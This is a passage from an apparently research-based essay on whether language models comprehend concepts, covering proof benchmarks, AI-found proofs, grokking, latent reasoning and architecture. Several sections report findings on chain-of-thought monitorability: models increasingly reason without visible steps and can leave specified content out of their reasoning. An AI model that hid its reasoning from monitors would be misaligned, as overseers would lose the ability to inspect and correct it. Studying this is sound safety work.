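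Two leading commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Terra, did much better from pictures alone, scoring 0.904 and 0.886. Ogata and colleagues did not test them with the rule or the attributes supplied. Their scores fell to 0.748 and 0.714 when the prompt no longer told them that a single shape, texture or pattern defined the concept. Part of that drop comes from the task becoming ambiguous. Without this information, "cat-shaped and furry" fits the evidence in my example just as well as "cat-shaped", so a model that rejects a scaly cat has not reasoned badly.

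### Steps that a model would reject

Scoring stated rules takes human judgement, but a computer can check a formal proof line by line. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) uses this kind of automatic checking in ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks in which models write proofs, check them and restore missing parts. The problems use only symbols, so knowing facts about the world doesn't help. The checking program ignores small notation mistakes and finds the first real error.

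Scores on ordinary mathematics tests were a poor guide to scores on ProofGrid. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 99.5 percent on the 2025 AIME, a competition for school students, slightly better than o3. But on one of ProofGrid's proof-writing tasks, o4-mini scored 6 percent and o3 scored 22 percent. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were less than four points apart on a popular mathematics benchmark but scored 35 and 94 percent on another ProofGrid task. Familiarity with competition problems may have raised the weaker models' scores on the ordinary tests.

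Models also often wrote proof steps that they rejected when shown the same steps alone. A model might, for example, conclude *p* from "if *p* then *q*" and *q*, and later correctly judge the inference invalid. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found this instability even in the best models they tested. It resembles the self-contradictions in the potemkin study, but it is better evidence because we can use formal logic to determine which of the two verdicts is right. The model had the relevant knowledge but did not use it while writing the proof.

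People can make the same mistake, and most of us have reread our own work and found an error we would have rejected in someone else's. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often had a good plan for a proof but carried it out badly. They left out the Tower of Hanoi because they think very long puzzles mostly test bookkeeping. Their problems fit in a few pages, so output limits can't explain the failures. When they published their results, no model could solve the hardest problems.

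### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize, consists of small games without instructions. A model has to find the rules by playing, including what each action does and what counts as winning. Its score also depends on how many actions this takes.

When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified both scores, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). So the weaknesses Ogata and colleagues found in small open models are not general limits of LLMs.

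Scoring doesn't require the model to state the rules, so it could in principle win with a rule that the designer did not intend. This is less likely than in ConceptARC, because a player who misunderstands an action will soon see it produce the wrong result, whereas a solver of a grid puzzle submits only one answer. A tester could still ask the model to write instructions for each game it had won and see whether someone else could play from them. The same model's scores also differed by 30 points between the two setups, so it is hard to treat either score as a direct measure of comprehension.

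### Proofs that are hard to read

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, criticised the conduct of AI companies but accepted that LLMs could solve major open problems in many fields (declaration published in Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). Two of the most famous open problems were solved in the next ten weeks.

On October 6, OpenAI released hundreds of results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many problems, guaranteeing an answer even slightly closer to the best one than standard methods do is as hard as solving a large class of problems that computer scientists believe no fast method can solve. One example is dividing the members of a network into two groups with as many connections as possible between them. A fast method from the 1990s always achieves at least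 about 87.8 percent of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee more if computer scientists are right about that class of problems.

The proof has a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". She said it cited irrelevant work and used earlier results without explaining how they could apply, despite theorems that seemed to rule this out. She also described its central construction as completely new and bizarre.

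On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. A simple formula estimates how many primes there are up to a number *n*, and the hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of *n*. For instance, there are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the estimate is off by about 130, while the square root of a million is 1,000.

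The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), confirming that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. Several independent programs checked the logic. Alpöge released no version for people to read. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first said such a version would run to more than 250,000 pages, then called that figure a joke and put the length at 60,000.

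### What mathematicians say is missing

In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expected mathematicians to be satisfied only when they could explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he thought would probably take years. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further, arguing that people should be able to understand a proof and share its ideas, and that a formal check of its steps does not replace this.

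These complaints are about what people understand. A mathematician could understand a theorem and still write an unreadable paper about it, so bad writing does not show that a model lacks comprehension. A correct proof does not show comprehension either, because a proof checker accepts a valid step however the model found it, and a system that tried enough steps might reach a proof without understanding why it worked. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador compares Claude's approach to the search that the computer Deep Blue used to beat Garry Kasparov at chess, though he adds that he is not a mathematician.

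According to Alpöge, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Claude played a larger part than that comparison suggests. Alpöge chose the initial direction, combining two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and then found a suitable place to apply them. From there, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. The proof derives from Sergei Stepanov's argument about a related problem involving polynomials. Stepanov counted the points where a polynomial is zero by making it zero many times over at each one. For example, a polynomial of degree 100 can have at most ten zeros if each is ten-fold.

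We can detect a repeated zero by differentiating the polynomial, but we can't differentiate a whole number, so the argument has no obvious counterpart for the primes. Claude suggested using a very long chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which would take the place of one repetition. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, the chain would have about √*X* lifts.

If this account is accurate, Claude identified what repeated zeros did in the old argument and found something else that could serve the same purpose. Using knowledge in a new form this way is much harder than reversing a sentence about a composer. It is also strong evidence against the suggestion by Mirzadeh and colleagues that LLMs only copy steps of reasoning from their training data, unless "copying" includes adapting an idea to a setting where nobody had made it work. However, the account comes from one person, who works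 for Anthropic and chose the examples.

### Whether the models can explain their proofs

Moshkovitz's experience provides some direct evidence. She asked Astra what the proof established about one of its components, a test that should accept data in the right form and usually reject data that is far from it. Astra gave reasonable statements of both properties by combining claims from all over the paper, which never answered her question in one place. Astra had the paper to work from, as a human reader would, so this shows that a model can explain a finished proof, but not that the system that found the proof could have explained what it was doing.

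Human experts have also worked out the ideas in at least one of these proofs, though not in most of them. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes the one they worked out, an earlier AI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis, which limits the error in the prime estimate to roughly *n* to the power 7/8. People could evidently understand its ideas, but this doesn't show how much of the explaining the model could have done.

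Mathematicians who use models every day still check the models' answers. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes giving a promising argument to two or three other models, asking them to find what is wrong with it, and then reading it critically himself. He finds their objections useful but does not treat their agreement as proof that the argument is correct. According to Anthropic, Claude itself recommended that a human number theorist validate its findings on an earlier result about the zeta function, which is central to the Riemann hypothesis.

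Number theorists could test a model's grasp of the Riemann proof without first reading all of it. In 1936, Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function that shares an important symmetry with the zeta function, but for which the equivalent of the Riemann hypothesis is false. Any correct proof must therefore use a property of the zeta function that theirs lacks. Someone who understood the proof could point to the step that fails for their function and explain why. A model could attempt the same, and a number theorist could check its answer by examining that step.

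## Whether scale or new components bring comprehension

GPT-2 could not reliably complete "Three plus five equals", while today's leading models can solve olympiad mathematics problems. The newer models were trained with far more data and computation and a great deal of posttraining, but like GPT-2, they were first trained to predict the next token. Some researchers conclude that comprehension emerges as models get better at this task. Others think these networks lack something that more of the same training won't supply, such as a separate memory or contact with the world through senses.

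### Why prediction could favour a rule

In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that predicting text well enough requires understanding whatever produced the text. He gave the example of a detective novel that ends by naming the culprit. A network that reliably predicts the name in novels it has never seen must have worked out something about the plot.

A counting argument supports him. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated in 2024 that a language model can store about two bits of knowledge per weight, or 200 billion bits for a model with 100 billion weights. There are a trillion pairs of whole numbers below a million, and each sum takes about 21 bits to store. A table of all the sums would need about 21 trillion bits, roughly a hundred times what the model could hold. A procedure for addition takes little space and also works for sums that never appeared in training. Training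 reduces prediction errors, so it should favour the procedure wherever the text contains enough sums.

Beckmann and Queloz reason similarly about concepts. They argue that a network predicts better if it uses one feature for the many descriptions of the same bridge.

The argument can be extended from using a rule to stating it. People often make up a rule for a game or a code, explain it, and then give examples. A network can't have memorised the consequences of a newly invented rule, so it will predict the examples better if the explanation guides how it processes them. This is a reply to Zhang's claim that next-token training provides no way for explanations to guide how a rule is used, but it works only where the explanation and the examples appear in the same text.

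However, the argument is only about which solution would predict best, and training may not find that solution. The best available solution may also be a shortcut, as with the network that predicted orbits without using Newton's law.

### How a network came to add on a circle

Researchers have watched some small networks replace memorised answers with a rule. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described the effect in 2022 and called it grokking, after a word for deep understanding in a Robert Heinlein novel. Their network soon got all its training questions right but did badly on new ones. After much more training on the same questions, it began to get nearly all the new ones right too.

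Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what changes inside such a network. Theirs added two numbers between 0 and 112 and gave the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 plus 50 makes 37. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The method it eventually learned has three steps:

- It places each number *a* on a circle at the angle 2π*ka*/113, where *k* is a fixed whole number, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine.
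- It combines the two numbers using the identity cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and the matching one for sine, which gives it the angle for *a* + *b*.
- It scores every possible answer *c* by cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 only at the right answer.

On any single circle, some wrong answer would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The network therefore used five circles with different values of *k* and added the scores, since a wrong answer that scores high on one circle scores low on others.

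The network memorised the training pairs in its first 1,400 passes through them. Over the next 8,000 passes it built the circular method, while its accuracy on new pairs stayed low. Then it lost the memorised answers, and its accuracy on new pairs rose sharply. The sudden improvement therefore came from a gradual change inside the network. By the end of the first stage, memorisation and the circular method both fitted the training pairs, so there was hardly any difference between their prediction errors. But Nanda and colleagues had also penalised large weights, and the circular method could fit the pairs with smaller ones. Beckmann and Queloz add that grokking usually makes a network simpler overall, which is hard to explain if networks only accumulate examples.

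### Which kinds of reasoning emerge this way

In 2024 Boshi Wang and colleagues tested whether a network could learn to reason from stored facts. They trained a small transformer from scratch on invented facts and on conclusions that followed from pairs of those facts. In the composition task, the model might learn that Ann's boss is Bob and that Bob was born in Leeds, and have to say where Ann's boss was born. In the comparison task, it might learn two people's ages and have to say who was older.

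The network learned to draw new conclusions of both kinds only after training many times as long as it took to memorise the examples. It learned sooner when the training data contained more conclusions per fact, but the total amount of data mattered little. This fits the counting argument, because a rule helps more when the network would otherwise have to memorise more conclusions.

A stricter test used facts that the network had learned but never used to draw a conclusion during training. The network could compare these facts but could not compose them. To compare two ages, it looked up both in its lower layers and compared them in its upper layers. To compose two facts, it identified Bob in its lower layers and then had to look up his birthplace in its upper layers. Those layers stored a birthplace only if some conclusion in training had required looking it up there. When Wang and colleagues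 made the upper layers reuse the weights of the lower ones, the network slowly learned to compose the unused facts as well. This helps explain why the models that Balesni and colleagues trained could not combine two newly learned facts without writing out their reasoning.

### From small networks to language models

These networks differ from LLMs in ways that could matter. Nanda's network processed the same pairs thousands of times, whereas an LLM sees most of its training text only once or a few times. This may strengthen the case that LLMs learn rules, because memorising a passage doesn't help a network that never sees it again. But the facts in ordinary text often follow no rule. A model can't calculate where Marie Curie was born, so it has to store her birthplace, and it may store much else in the same way.

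Some evidence suggests that the toy results hold in large language models. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three LLMs also add using angles on circles, though none had been trained specially for arithmetic. In 2025 Ziyue Li and colleagues reported signs of grokking during the pretraining of a 7-billion-weight model. The model went through the change at different times for different groups of text, which would explain why a model's overall performance can improve smoothly.

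Other evidence is less favourable. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks hardly learned to judge which of two people studied the luckier subject without writing out intermediate steps, whereas Wang and colleagues' network learned to compare ages. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their networks on the facts first and the comparisons afterwards, while Wang and colleagues mixed the two from the start and trained for much longer. LLMs also tend to combine general methods with rougher ones, as Claude did when it added 36 and 59. So the results from toy networks show that training on prediction can produce a general method, but researchers still have to examine an LLM to find out whether it has one for a particular concept.

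Grokking also doesn't produce explicit knowledge. Nanda's network could not state its method, and researchers who knew trigonometry well had to describe it. In Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's terms, the rule was knowledge in the network but not knowledge to the network.

### Written reasoning as redescription

If prediction produces rules that a model only uses implicitly, something else may have to make them explicit. Written reasoning is the part of current systems that most resembles Karmiloff-Smith's redescription. It turns information in the weights into sentences that the same network can check and combine. A child who redescribes knowledge keeps the new representation, but a model loses its reasoning when the conversation ends, unless its developers later train it on what it wrote.

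Developers train reasoning models to produce such text, and researchers disagree about whether this training adds an ability or brings out an existing one. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes the company's work on this training as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought" and recalls seeing the first convincing results in mid-2023.

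Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this idea on nine pairs of models, each made up of a reasoning model and the base model its developers had started from. They sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's written reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or going back to an earlier step. For each category, they found a direction that made the base model behave that way when they added it to the model's activations.

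They then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the solution while the reasoning model processed the same text. Where the two predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which direction to add. With reasoning models trained purely by reinforcement learning, the hybrid made up about 76 percent of the difference between the base and reasoning models on three sets of mathematics problems. If the base model solved 40 percent of the problems and the reasoning model 80 percent, the hybrid would solve about 70 percent. The researchers had to steer only 5 to 12 percent of the tokens.

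The hybrids made up much less of the difference for models that had learned by imitating another model's written reasoning, a method called distillation. They made up only 11 percent on average, and those built on the smallest models made up almost none. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones.

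However, the hybrid still depends on the trained reasoning model. It consults that model at every token, and the researchers fitted the added directions to the model's choices. The directions are too few to contain the answers to hundreds of problems, but the decisions about when to add them could contain much of what the reasoning model had learned. The tests covered only mathematics, and the largest models had 32 billion weights. Knowing when to check a result is also part of comprehension. A student who can check her work but never thinks to has less command of the subject than one who checks it at the right moments.

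### Reasoning without writing

If comprehension depended on written reasoning, models should improve little at tasks they must answer without it. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the non-profit Redwood Research, measures how long people take to do tasks that a model, without written reasoning, completes with a 50% success rate. These times doubled about half as fast as the equivalent times for software tasks with written reasoning, which doubled every 182 days. Redwood Research attributes most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning.

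Models' ability to reason without writing out steps has since improved sharply. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. According to figures from the study published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any steps that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed problems that would take about 6 minutes. At the rates Redwood measured in different subjects, an increase of this size would take roughly two to three years, though the two studies used different problems.

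The improvement seems to come largely from pretraining. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, found that models reason better without writing out their steps when their base models have lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. It is the exponential of the average −log *P*, where *P* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain as if choosing among eight equally likely tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles further evidence of the same relationship. As the emergence argument predicts, models that get better at predicting text also get better at something their developers did not directly train them to do.

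These results make it hard to equate explicit knowledge with written knowledge. Someone who multiplies 17 by 6 in her head by adding 60 and 42 is using explicit knowledge, because she chose the steps and can report them. A model that combines three facts without writing out its steps meets one condition for explicit knowledge, the ability to combine what it knows. To test the other conditions, we could ask it afterwards which intermediate facts it used, compare its answer with the features that were active, and ask it to reach the same result another way. Claude gave a false account of carrying the 1, so we can't assume that a model would pass. Getting better at unwritten reasoning could therefore give a model more command of its knowledge while making that knowledge harder for others to inspect.

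### Tools and symbolic components

Tools can do the exact calculations that a network does unreliably. Chen and colleagues had models write tests for computer programs, each pairing an input with the output that a correct program should produce. The models chose inputs that could expose faults but often gave the wrong outputs, so their tests rejected many correct programs. When the researchers replaced the wrong outputs with the results of running a correct program, they got 3.3 to 10.6 times as many usable sets of tests. The corrected tests still caught about 94 percent of faulty programs.

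The models evidently knew something about where programs go wrong, and the tool did the calculation. But the repair needed a correct program, which people asking a model for tests often don't have. A tool also can't provide the idea of what to calculate.

The psychologist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks need built-in symbolic components, which store rules explicitly and apply them to any suitable case. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in 2024, had such a component. A language model suggested points and lines to add to a diagram, and a symbolic program worked out everything that followed from them. Together they solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, while the symbolic program alone solved 14. In July 2025, however, reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary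 language, without a symbolic program.

### Explicit memory and knowledge stores

Park (2026) argues in *Position* that LLMs need an equivalent of the hippocampus, a part of the brain that stores new facts and events after a single exposure. Park compares LLM training to the way people form habits, because both happen gradually, are driven by errors, and lead to automatic responses. In Park's example, a person works out 17 × 6 from the concepts of number and multiplication. Park compares an LLM that writes the same steps to someone operating an abacus without understanding the numbers.

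The proposed memory would convert an experience, represented by a list of numbers *E*, into an index *S* in which almost every entry is zero. One table, *P*, would link the active entries to the original experience, so that *P*ᵀ*S* ≈ *E*. Another table, *A*, would record which entries had been active together. Given a fragment of the experience, the system would use *A* to find the missing entries and *P* to rebuild the whole, as the word "summer" may bring back a particular beach. It would also have to keep similar experiences apart and store each one immediately, without relying on prediction errors.

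Such a memory would let a model keep learning after training, which current models can do only to a limited extent. It is much less clear that comprehension requires it. Park cites a 1997 study by Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues of three young people whose hippocampus was damaged early in life. They could hardly remember the events of their day, but they went to ordinary schools, learned to read, and had factual knowledge in or near the normal range. If people can acquire concepts with a badly damaged hippocampus, a model's lack of a hippocampus is weak evidence that it has no concepts.

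Park's position is also difficult to test by ordinary performance, because Park attributes LLMs' failures to their lack of explicit memory and their successes to the enormous scale of their implicit learning. Park recognises this problem and proposes training a model on addition and the definition of multiplication, but no multiplication problems, and then asking it to multiply. This is a good test of whether a model can reason from a definition. But if an ordinary LLM passed it, the natural conclusion would be that comprehension does not need explicit memory.

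*Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing knowledge outside any model, as readable text, tables, rules and programs that many AI systems could use and correct. Each entry would record its content and form, the conditions under which it holds, where it came from, and how well established it is. For example, an AI agent that had trouble with online payments might add instructions to check the order history before retrying a checkout request that timed out after payment.

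Gao and colleagues call knowledge explicit if someone can read, cite and revise it separately from the system that produced it. A cookery book meets this definition, so explicit knowledge in this sense doesn't require comprehension. A store of such knowledge would make it easier to check and pass on, and a model could consult the store for facts that training had left hard to retrieve. But the model might not apply what it read. The poker agent had the right rule available and still made decisions that did not follow from it. Gao and colleagues accept that they need to compare their system with agents that work directly from raw records, and they regard turning such records into usable knowledge as the main unsolved problem.

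### Learning through the senses

In 1990 the psychologist Stevan Harnad compared a system that has only symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only with other Chinese words. He proposed connecting some of the symbols to things through the senses. The computer scientist Yann LeCun makes the related argument that AI should learn how the world works mainly from video and similar data. In 2025 Meta, where LeCun then worked, trained a network called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then on 62 hours of robot recordings. The network could then plan how a robot arm should pick up unfamiliar objects.

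This is good evidence that a network learns things from video that help it act in the world, but it doesn't show that someone needs sensory experience of a thing to comprehend it. Judy Kim and colleagues reported in 2021 that people born blind reason about colour much as sighted people do, for instance when judging whether two objects of an invented type would be the same colour. Blind people have other senses, so a defender of grounding can reply that some concepts must come from experience even if colour concepts don't have to. But many concepts on which LLMs have failed, such as slant rhyme and Pareto optimality, have little to do with sight or touch. Most leading models also already learn from images, and the models that Ogata and colleagues tested had more trouble with pictures than with descriptions.

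### Control over one's own reasoning

Applying knowledge on purpose requires some control over one's thinking. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported a test of whether models could follow instructions about their written reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or use only lower-case letters. Compliance rates for the 13 models ranged from 0.1 to 15.4 percent. The models often wrote that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it.

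This looks like stating knowledge without using it, but people have similar trouble. In a 1987 experiment by Daniel Wegner and colleagues, people trying not to think of a white bear kept thinking of one. Avoiding capital letters also has little to do with understanding a problem. Asking a model to solve a problem by one method and then by another would be more informative.

Newer models are better at controlling their reasoning, even without a separate component for it. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that recent models were more successful at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The effect of reinforcement learning is less clear. OpenAI's March study found that it reduced one small model's control more than tenfold, but the company's November study found that it can increase control.

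### What changed between generations

Scores from different benchmarks can't show whether a particular weakness has gone away. A better comparison gives the same test to older and newer models, as these studies did:

| Test | Older model | Newer model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine two facts without writing | GPT-4: 9.7% | Gemini 3 Pro: 60% | Greenblatt |
| Combine three facts without writing | GPT-4: 3.9% | Gemini 3 Pro: 34% | Greenblatt |
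| Combine four facts without writing | GPT-4: near chance | Gemini 3 Pro: near chance | Greenblatt |
| Hardest mathematics solved without writing, in student time | Best earlier model: about 6 minutes | GPT-6 Astra: about 40 minutes | 凤凰网科技 |
| Find the rules of new games (ARC-AGI-3, standard setup) | Leading models, March 2026: under 1% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 70.3% | ARC Prize |

The gaps on two facts, three facts and unfamiliar games shrank. Claude Opus 4, which came out between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored 31 percent on two facts and 7 percent on three. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt also checks a prediction by the researcher Leo Gao, who suggested in January 2023 that future models would continue to struggle with such questions. Gao proposed asking for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died,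 which is 92 plus 76. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered correctly in all 128 attempts.

Gao's harder question was which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The answer is lead, number 82. Gemini got it right 80 percent of the time, but Opus 4.5 never did. On a larger set of such questions, Gemini scored 36.0 percent and Opus 4.5 scored 7.3 percent. The gap now appears on a harder task. The models can find two facts and add them, but they often fail when they must then look up a fact about the total. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra can combine about four or five facts but still does better when it can write.

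A gap that moves in this way looks more like limited capacity than a missing concept. People who can multiply two-digit numbers in their heads usually need paper for four-digit numbers, and we don't conclude that they misunderstand multiplication. But some gaps have barely changed. The gap between judging and listing was almost as big in the largest Qwen2.5 model as in the smallest, though written reasoning can close it. We need newer results to tell whether other weaknesses, such as the potemkin failures, have changed.

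### Whether the limits are architectural

Zhang attributes models' failures partly to the design of the transformer. One well-established limit of that design is that a transformer can carry out only so many steps in sequence before it produces a token, because its number of layers is fixed. Google DeepMind measures this limit as the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through something people can read, such as written text. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on that measure. Writing a token restarts the computation at the lowest layer. Looping, which runs the same layers repeatedly, instead adds steps that nobody can read. Ten layers run five times, for example, allow as many steps in sequence as fifty layers run once.

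Greenblatt's results suggest that models do run into this limit. The models were better at adding several separate facts, which a network can look up at the same time, than at following a chain in which each fact depends on the last. But the limit doesn't fully explain how well models perform. Greenblatt's earlier *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that meaningless extra tokens raised Opus 4.5's score on competition mathematics from 45 to 51 percent when it could not write out its reasoning, although models released before 2024 had gained nothing from them. In an ordinary transformer, such tokens allow more parallel computation but not a longer sequence of steps, so newer models must have learned to use computation that the design already allowed.

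OpenAI changed both the design and the training of GPT-6 Astra, so their effects are hard to separate. Astra uses recurrent depth, a form of looping, but according to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI attributes the model's greater skill at unwritten reasoning to general gains in capability and not to its architecture. In its November study, however, OpenAI found that some architectural changes help. To find out how much looping contributed, OpenAI would have to compare Astra with a model trained on the same data but without looping.

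Many of the other failures can't be due to architecture alone, because the same kind of network succeeds after different training. Nanda's network first memorised sums and later calculated them, with no change to its design. Researchers have also taught ordinary transformers to reverse learned facts by changing only the training data. Making models much larger has not by itself removed the reversal curse, but its cause lies in what the training rewards.
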